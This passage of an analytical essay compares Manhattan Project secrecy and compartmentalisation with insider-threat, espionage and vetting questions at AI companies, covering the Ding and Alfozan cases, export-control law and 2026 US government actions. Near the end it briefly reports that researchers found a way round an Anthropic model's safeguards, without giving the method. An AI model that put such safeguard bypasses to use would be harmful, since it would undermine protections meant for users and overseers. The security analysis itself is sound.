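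The government would also have had to act on the idea. Szilard complained that the work had too little money until December 1941. He blamed other delays on administrators' bad decisions, including four months lost on an inadequate engineering firm and five months lost by moving an experimental reactor from the Chicago area to Tennessee. He thought all these mistakes came from the same refusal to listen to scientists, but officials could have chosen the wrong firm even if they had allowed free discussion.

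Szilard was also too pessimistic about the project. In February 1944 he thought the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and the reactors at Hanford each had only about an even chance of working properly, but both worked.

The historian Stanley Goldberg, who studied the same dispute from Groves's side, wrote in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports Goldberg's view that Groves was a genius at organisation who broke an enormous task into manageable pieces and put them back together in under three years. On his first day in charge, Groves got the project the highest priority for scarce supplies by threatening to report a reluctant official to the president. More open discussion would not have solved that supply problem, and the project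 spent most of its money on building and running plants.

Compartmentalisation may still have harmed the research, despite Goldberg's argument. A better method of separating uranium might have saved a great deal of construction, and Szilard thought more physicists would have looked for one if they had known the basic facts, though nobody can say what they would have found. A delay of a few months in 1940 and 1941 is plausible, but the cause would have been civilian rules that were in force about two years before Groves took over.

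Szilard's memorandum is better evidence of smaller, everyday harms. Urey's group had a process for making heavy water, a material used in some reactors. They expected it to need a third or a quarter as much coal as the process Du Pont had chosen. They asked to discuss it with another chemical firm, but officials refused, saying that secrecy required keeping other firms out.

Szilard also described what the Chicago laboratory called the "question-answer" game. Du Pont, which was building the Hanford reactors, might ask the scientists how far apart the reactors had to be for safety. Asked only that, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answer ten miles. If someone had asked them to balance safety against the waste of labour and materials, Szilard wrote, they would have given a very different answer. The Hanford site needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railway.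 Part of the fault lay in splitting the work between two organisations, which can happen without any secrecy. But a need-to-know rule creates the same problem on purpose, because people who see only one part of a decision cannot weigh it against the rest.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

Ignorance could also put people in danger. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, describes the best-known case in *Los Alamos From Below*. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why. The Army objected because it wanted to keep knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos, but eventually let him go. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. When he asked about the enriched material, they said they saw no reason not to handle it the same way.

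The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. It did not know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons are much better at causing fission. Enriched uranium dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though there would be no explosion like the one at Hiroshima.

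Los Alamos worked out how much fissile material could safely be kept together, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain. A colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do without telling them how neutrons work. In a passage reproduced by the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013), Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand". He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were fully informed.

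The colonel gave way, and Feynman told the staff why they had to keep batches of uranium apart and how cadmium could absorb stray neutrons. They then set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. A worker who knows only how much uranium a room may hold has no reason to worry about the uranium on the other side of the wall unless he also understands neutrons.

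Feynman told this story about thirty years later, and he may have exaggerated when he said the plant "would have blown up". Groves, in a memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Uranium is toxic as well as radioactive*, counted eight fatal accidents in the project's plant operations up to the end of 1946. Five people were electrocuted, and the others died from gas, burns and a fall. No chain reaction killed anyone in the plants, as one would expect if the new precautions worked, but this does not show how close Oak Ridge had come to an accident.

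Feynman also gave an example in which secrecy slowed the work. The Army sent technically gifted young soldiers to Los Alamos to run calculations on punched-card machines, without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credited the explanation, and said the soldiers began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. Some of the gain, though, probably came from practice and from a new way of running several problems at once.

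Secrecy can also leave fewer people able to spot bad work. LASG, a group that follows the Los Alamos laboratory critically, quotes on its website a young weapons designer who worked there long after the war and complained that nobody reviewed his group's work. "People can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows," he said. He was unhappy and hoped to leave, so his account is hardly neutral, but the people best placed to check his claim would also have needed a clearance.

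### Secret patents in the Second World War

These stories come from people with strong opinions about the rules. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) comes closer to measuring the effects of secrecy. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office then stopped examining the application. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disclosed their inventions could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years.

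The US Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders by June 1945, covering about one patent application in 25. The applications dealt with subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government cancelled nearly all of the orders at once on 30 November 1945.

Gross measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the secret ones. He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which attract more citations anyway. Instead he used the fact that the orders ended together. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for a few months. If $C$ is the share of patents that a later patent cited, his comparison was, in simplified form,

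$$\left(C^{\text{secret}}_{1945}-C^{\text{open}}_{1945}\right)-\left(C^{\text{secret}}_{1940}-C^{\text{open}}_{1940}\right)$$

Each bracket compares secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and year. A positive result means inventions kept secret for less time did better.

Among firms and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. The difference appeared mainly in inventions from three or four years later and then faded. So other inventors seem to have lost several years of follow-on work, but not to have overlooked the secret inventions permanently.

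To measure commercial use, Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company, and other products may have served the same purpose in the meantime.

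Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks small firms are more likely to have cut back or redirected their research.

The policy did achieve its purpose. Before 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words did. They became much more common once the secrecy orders ended.

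The study is only partly relevant to secret laboratories. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for much longer, and a secrecy order mainly keeps an invention from outsiders, whereas compartmentalisation keeps it from colleagues. His most relevant finding is that firms with government research contracts had no detectable loss of citations. Those firms could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This is consistent with secrecy doing less harm when the people who need a result can still get it, although the contractors may also have differed from other firms in other ways.

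### Keeping Congress in the dark

Secrecy also weakened outside oversight. At first the Manhattan Project was funded from a general budget for Army engineering, so it did not have to tell Congress what the money was for. This became impractical when its leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, and Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

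On 18 February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall met three leaders of the House of Representatives. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that the legislators promised to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Seven of the 531 members of Congress had then been briefed, and the others voted for the spending on trust.

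Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the committee that approved spending, wanted to visit Oak Ridge in late 1943, but War Department officials talked him out of it. In February 1945 he said he had heard rumours of extravagance and waste and would not approve the next budget without more information. According to the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Stimson asked Groves how to keep a congressman away from the site. Stimson and another member of the committee persuaded Engel not to object in public by promising him a visit to some of the project's facilities. In May five congressmen, including Engel, spent two days at Oak Ridge on a tour guided by Groves and the district engineer, and came back satisfied. By then the project's main spending decisions had already been made.

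The case for this arrangement is that a debate in Congress would have revealed to Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union that the United States was spending a fortune on a new weapon. The arrangement also let the project take risks that legislators might have refused. The Hanford plant, for example, cost about $300 million by Szilard's figures, and Du Pont was building it without first testing the design in a pilot plant. Szilard called such risks foolhardy, but conceded that success would justify them. The plant worked, and the caution that a committee would probably have demanded could have delayed the project by months.

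The same freedom would have protected a bad decision. Szilard and his colleagues believed officials were making expensive mistakes, but they could not lawfully complain to Congress, and the legislators who suspected waste did not know whom to ask. The concealment therefore turned out well partly because the project's leaders were competent and the plants worked.

Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, argues that the wartime nuclear project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including "black" budgets and telling Congress as little as possible. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein says that nuclear secrecy has discouraged public debate on questions such as whether the president alone should be able to order a nuclear attack. The argument for hiding a wartime project from an enemy does not justify discouraging such debate, because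 a country can discuss who should control its weapons without revealing how to build them.

### Internal secrecy at AI companies

AI companies face a similar choice about how much their own staff can see. The shared code repository that insiders described at OpenAI was close to the opposite of Groves's system. The wartime cases suggest how dividing up that repository might harm the research, but these are predictions, and AI research differs from bomb research in ways that could make the harm larger or smaller.

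Secrecy would probably hurt collaboration most between teams that do not know their problems overlap, as at Columbia in 1940. A lost idea might be easier to rediscover in AI, where a team can often test an idea in days without building a plant. But a delay of a few months does more harm when competitors are only a few months behind.

Secrecy could also harm safety work. Segrè noticed the danger at Oak Ridge because he knew things that the staff there did not, and because the Army eventually let him look around. When only the team that trained an AI model knows how it was trained, fewer people can notice a mistake in its safety tests. A company could give its safety reviewers wide access, but they would then be among the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

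Strict rules might also put off recruits. Condon could return to Westinghouse, and a good AI researcher who dislikes the rules can usually move to a competitor, taking whatever they have memorised.

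## What has been stolen from AI companies, and who is trying?

American prosecutors have brought two prominent cases against engineers at leading AI companies. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing over 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google. Abdulrahman Alfozan is charged with hiding a recorder in a conference room at OpenAI and has pleaded not guilty. No conviction for spying for a foreign government stands in either case, but at least one security firm believes China has already got into every leading laboratory.

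### What a spy would want

| Target | Rough size | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One or two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters | Staff who run the training and serving systems |
| Algorithmic secrets | Anything from a sentence to a few files of code | Researchers on the project, and sometimes anyone who can read the company's code |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Thousands of pages | Hardware and infrastructure engineers, and some suppliers |
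| Plans | An hour's conversation | Executives and the people who brief them |

A model with a trillion weights usually takes up one or two terabytes, because each weight is stored in one or two bytes. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models. Copying one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, so stealing the file is feasible, but a company that watches for large transfers can notice it. Every data centre that serves the model needs a copy, but most employees only use the model and have no reason to access the file.

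Designs are easier to steal than weights but harder to steal than algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can remember. Nobody can memorise thousands of pages of designs, but the files are small and look like ordinary office documents. Plans lose their value fastest, but a rival who learns what a company will release next, or which government it is negotiating with, may need only a few weeks to profit.

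The Google case is about designs, and the OpenAI case is mainly about what people said in meetings. Neither is about model weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. He began taking files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. They included chip designs that Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

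Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded the material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The original March 2024 indictment alleged that he first converted the files to another format on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google questioned him about uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after he started. The indictment also alleged that while he was in China that month, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look like he was at work.

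By then he had founded Zhisuan, a company in Shanghai, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed out that he had stressed China's national AI policies to investors. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, writing that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

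In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had deliberately worked with the Chinese government. It showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. His lawyer had told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

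Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. Even the larger fine is tiny compared with the cost of developing an AI chip, so the sentence may do little to deter other engineers with offers from competitors.

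In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It acted under a law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government can impose sanctions without first proving its case to a jury, so they do not restore what the judge threw out.

The case establishes that an engineer at one of the world's most capable technology companies could take thousands of pages over nearly a year without anyone stopping him. It also fits the usual pattern of an insider who turns after joining. It shows much less about Chinese intelligence, because no court has found that an official asked for the files or received them.

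### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against him. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

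People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. A recorder there could bypass every access rule on the company's computers, because senior people's conversations combine information that those rules keep separate.

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not allege spying. In an October filing, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government "or both", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They added that more serious charges might follow.

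Prosecutors later alleged that investigators had found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets and at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. They also say investigators found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports another allegation, that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. Dozens of recordings would be a lot for a device that was in place for two days, so if the allegation is right, OpenAI probably missed some earlier recording.

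The evidence of a Saudi connection is suggestive but ambiguous. Prosecutors say Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. They also say he planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October, on one-way tickets that the Saudi government had booked. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, which the judge compared to a "blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

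A government might do all this for a spy, or for a talented citizen in trouble whom it wanted to hire. The Oregonian reported in 2019 that Saudi Arabia had paid bail for several of its students facing ordinary criminal charges in Oregon, so the offer to pay is weaker evidence of espionage than it first appears.

Judge Alex Tse held Alfozan as a flight risk in October but agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The next day they asked the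 court to take him back into custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the hearing was due on 3 December.

Officials have described the case in stronger terms than the charge supports. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". Prosecutors have not charged a foreign role so far, though they may later prove one.

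### Departing staff

AI companies also accuse one another of theft, usually after somebody changes jobs. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that the company had poached its employees and encouraged them to take confidential information. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

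Such suits are hard to win because departing researchers legitimately take a lot of knowledge with them. Eight people who remember how xAI trains its models could be worth more to a competitor than a folder of documents, and they have every right to change employers. It is much harder to show in court that a former employee's good idea at the new firm was the old firm's secret than to show that somebody copied files.

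This gives foreign states an alternative to spying. A government that wants an AI company's methods can offer the company's researchers well-paid jobs in its own country and also gain their tacit knowledge, which a spy could not copy from documents. A job offer like the one prosecutors describe in the Alfozan case is legal in itself, but an employee who secretly collects material for the new employer commits a crime.

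### False applicants and other approaches

Anthropic's securities filing for its stock-market listing lists job applicants who use false identities as a risk. The risk is real, although companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In July 2025, a federal court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote computing jobs under stolen identities. Her scheme reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

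Most of these workers seem to have wanted wages, which help fund the North Korean government. But anyone hired under a false name also gets a laptop and a password, and could steal files. The method works best for remote jobs, where nobody meets the new employee in person. It would work poorly for getting into a small research team that shares one office and knows most people in its field, but a growing AI company also hires many people for routine technical work.

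Reports of suspected romantic approaches to AI engineers are harder to assess. The method is real, since Benjamin Bishop gave away American war plans during an affair. But an engineer in San Francisco may meet many people with foreign connections and an interest in AI, and nearly all of them will be harmless. Without evidence that an intelligence service arranged the meeting, such a suspicion proves very little, and it could easily lead a company to treat employees unfairly over whom they date.

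DCSA, the agency that conducts most federal background checks, also collects reports from contractors with security clearances about suspicious approaches to their staff. These reports are better evidence than rumour because the contractors have a duty to report and trained staff to do it, but they measure foreign interest rather than success. The total can rise because foreign services are trying harder or because contractors are reporting more carefully, and employees are least likely to mention the approaches that worked. The reports are also weak evidence about AI companies, most of whose staff do not work under these rules.

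### Has China penetrated every leading laboratory?

Gladstone AI, an American firm that wrote a report on AI risks for the State Department in 2024, says that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading AI laboratories. Its assessment relies largely on interviews, often with people it does not name, so outsiders cannot check it. The public cases establish far less, but they do not refute Gladstone's claim, because spies who were never caught would not appear in them.

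"Penetrated" could mean that one employee at each company tells a Chinese contact what colleagues are working on, or that Chinese intelligence can copy the model weights whenever it likes. The first is far more likely, and evidence for it would be little help in judging whether anyone had stolen a model.

For the weaker meaning, the calculation from the Manhattan Project is a useful guide. Take a company of 4,500 people, about the size of OpenAI before its latest expansion. If one employee in a thousand is a spy, the chance of having at least one is

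$$1-(1-0.001)^{4500}\approx 99\%$$

If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is about 4 per cent. The first rate is at the low end of the estimates for wartime Los Alamos, and the second is a rough estimate for Americans with clearances. So Gladstone's claim is reasonable if an AI company today resembles Los Alamos, but much too strong if it resembles the ordinary cleared workforce.

AI companies are an obvious target for a rival state, as Los Alamos was, and they check their staff less thoroughly than the government checks people with clearances. But the Soviet Union benefited from volunteers who believed in Communism, and China's government probably has much less ideological appeal to AI engineers. The true rate may well lie between the rates these two comparisons suggest, which is a wide range.

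Gladstone's claim is harder to support because it covers all the leading laboratories. If there are five and the chances are independent, being 95 per cent sure that China has a source in every one requires being about 99 per cent sure of each. The chances are probably not independent, since the same intelligence service would be trying the same methods on similar companies. That makes the claim easier to believe, but it also means that if the methods failed at one company, they may have failed at several.

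The lack of a proven case should count for something. Suppose that China had a source in all five laboratories, and that each source had a 20 per cent chance of being publicly exposed by now. The chance that none would have come to light is

$$0.8^5\approx 33\%$$

If there were no sources, silence would be certain, so it is three times as likely with no sources as with five. Somebody who had given the "all" theory a 90 per cent chance against the "none" theory should lower that to about 75 per cent. The 20 per cent is only a guess, but it would have to be much higher for a few years of silence to settle the question. At Los Alamos, no spy was exposed until 1949, about five years after the spying began.

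The cases that become public are also biased towards careless people. Ding left copies in an account under his own name, and whoever bugged OpenAI left the recorder where staff could find it. A trained agent would probably be more careful, so the people who have been prosecuted may not be representative of those still inside the companies.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose thefts. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April. It believed that the hacker was a private individual and did not inform the FBI. The hacker was apparently neither an insider nor a foreign agent. The public learned of the theft only in July 2024, more than a year later, when the New York Times reported it.

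The number of prosecutions also depends on how many people are investigating. The Justice Department announced the Ding case as work coordinated through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which it had set up with the Commerce Department in 2023 and which the government has since disbanded. The FBI still investigates such thefts, but if the loss of the strike force leads to fewer cases, that will not mean there is less spying. The companies have hired former intelligence officers, which suggests that they take the threat seriously, though they would do so even if spies had only approached them and stolen nothing.

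Better evidence could come from a defector or an intercepted message that identifies a source, as happened with Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs. A copy of a company's weights on a foreign server would be nearly conclusive evidence that somebody had stolen them, but not that an insider had. A foreign laboratory might also start using a company's unpublished method with the same arbitrary settings and mistakes. Capable researchers often have the same idea independently, so the method alone would prove little, but shared mistakes are hard to explain by coincidence.

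Showing that Gladstone is wrong would be much harder. Independent investigators could examine several years of access records at each company and plant false documents to see whether any turned up abroad. If they found nothing, they could be fairly confident that nobody had copied the weights through the systems they had checked. But they could not rule out that a researcher had remembered what was said in a meeting and repeated it to a friend.

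## How should a fast-growing AI company choose and check its staff?

At the start of 2023 Anthropic had 85 employees. It reached 300 later that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, as Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had grown to about 950 and then slowed hiring to maintain quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, according to Contrary Research. The slowdown did not last, and Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its share filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

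Anthropic's staff has doubled about every nine months since late 2024, a little faster than Bletchley Park's did during the war. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Doubling every nine months would produce about that median if few people left.

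Many of the people these companies want come from abroad, often from China. Just Security reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Of these China-educated researchers, 72 per cent now work at American institutions. The companies do not publish figures for their own staff, and some people with Chinese degrees are now American citizens.

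Counterintelligence hiring has grown too. Anthropic hired nine people for such work in 2024 and another 47 in 2025 and 2026, according to data that Ma reports, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. If all 56 of Anthropic's recruits stayed, the company has about one for every 95 employees. Its counterintelligence hiring grew by a factor of about 2.4 between 2025 and 2026, while a workforce that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of about 2.5 in a year. So the security effort is growing roughly as fast as the number of people to watch, and probably no faster.

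Each employee can also do more than before. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. An employee who used agents to search internal documents on behalf of a foreign intelligence service might be hard to distinguish from colleagues running similar searches for honest reasons. But junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and an experienced recruit has a longer history to check than Theodore Hall had at 19.

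### Vetting in proportion to access

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose that AI companies match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do with their access. For most employees, companies would only check immigration status and search for their names on government lists of restricted people. They would look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through vetting close to that for a government clearance. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would weigh their foreign ties and financial problems under the guidelines that US officials use for clearances. The company would then vet them continuously.

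The table works this through for an imagined company of 5,000. The numbers of people and hours are guesses.

| Access | People | Check | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 4,000 | Immigration status and government lists | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Unreleased models and dangerous-capability tests | 900 | Review of foreign contacts | 10 | 9,000 |
| Moving weights or disabling safeguards | 100 | Near-government investigation | 60 | 6,000 |

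That is 17,000 hours, or a year's work for ten investigators at 1,700 hours each. Giving everyone the fullest check would take 300,000 hours and about 176 investigators. If the company doubled in nine months and kept the same proportions, it would need about 13 investigators for the new arrivals alone.

The total depends heavily on how the company arranges access. If it keeps most of its code in one shared repository, as OpenAI employees described, so that 3,000 engineers need the middle check, the total rises to about 37,000 hours. Splitting up the repository would cut that work by more than half and limit what any spy could take. According to Constantin, Meta has done something similar with its offices, putting its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

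The proposal's lightest check, a search of government lists, will not catch an applicant who uses a stolen identity with a clean record, so that check should also confirm the applicant's identity, preferably in person. The top group should include people with unusually broad knowledge as well as those who can reach the weights. A senior researcher may remember several years of algorithmic secrets, and an executive's assistant may hear every important plan. The recorder that staff found at OpenAI was in an executive conference room, away from the weights.

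The middle check is the most likely to treat innocent people unfairly. Suppose that 200 of the 900 people in that group grew up in China and 150 of those regularly call or visit their parents. A reviewer who treats every continuing contact as a warning will flag all 150. Even if one of them is a spy, the other 149 are not, and the company will have learned little except where their families live. Such a flag is a poor reason to refuse access, but it is a reason to ask what the contact involves and whether anybody has shown an interest in the person's work.

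### What the law requires and forbids

American export rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Such a "deemed export" may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under the rule for decades. They generally manage it with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access the controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

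An aerospace firm can track access to controlled information by logging who opened which drawing. This is harder at an AI company, because a model can produce controlled information that was not in any file. Internal models are also usually more capable and less restricted than public ones. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging what staff ask internal models and what the models produce. These logs would help investigators find misuse, but they would also tempt spies, because they record what the company's best researchers are working on.

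Some employees will still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Companies can share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The rules for military technology are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules, so it may have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw out information about weapons. That would exclude them from a few projects, but not from the company's models in general.

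The military rules also contain a more flexible test. Under section 126.18 of the arms-export regulations, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. In the cases the section covers, an organisation can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. The section was written for foreign organisations that receive American defence goods, so an AI company in California can use the same test in its own screening but cannot rely on the section as an exemption.

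Anti-discrimination law limits how a company can screen staff on its own initiative. Federal civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Immigration law separately forbids them to turn away citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain security requirements that the government has imposed, but not for a manager's general unease about a country. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The safest approach is to ask everyone who will have the same access the same questions, and to decide whom to hire before working out who needs an export licence.

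Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A spy who requested the report would learn what the company knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

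But most people who asked for a copy would be innocent, and some reports would contain mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name. The Manhattan Project gave the people it rejected no appeal, and a company that did the same would seldom learn which of its rejections were wrong. Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change would be easier to defend if rejected applicants could ask someone independent to review the evidence.

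### What the government did in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These "may include" sharing intelligence on threats, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". Government help with vetting would be valuable because agencies hold intelligence records that no company can search. But the memorandum did not oblige agencies to vet anybody, or specify whom they would check and what a company should do with the results.

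A week later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. From 12 June the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model, even if that person had been vetted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, and its foreign staff lost access too.

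The letter seems to have been about the safety of Fable 5, not spies among the staff. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way to get round the model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found, according to MLex (2026). The company called the flaw narrow and said other public models could do the same things. The dispute affected Anthropic's foreign employees because the export rules treated them like customers abroad.

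The department probably used its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used that power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

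The decision settled the matter only for those two models, and officials could send another company the same kind of letter. They had already considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. Industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order. A foreign researcher choosing between job offers now has to consider that a letter could stop their work overnight, whatever their record.

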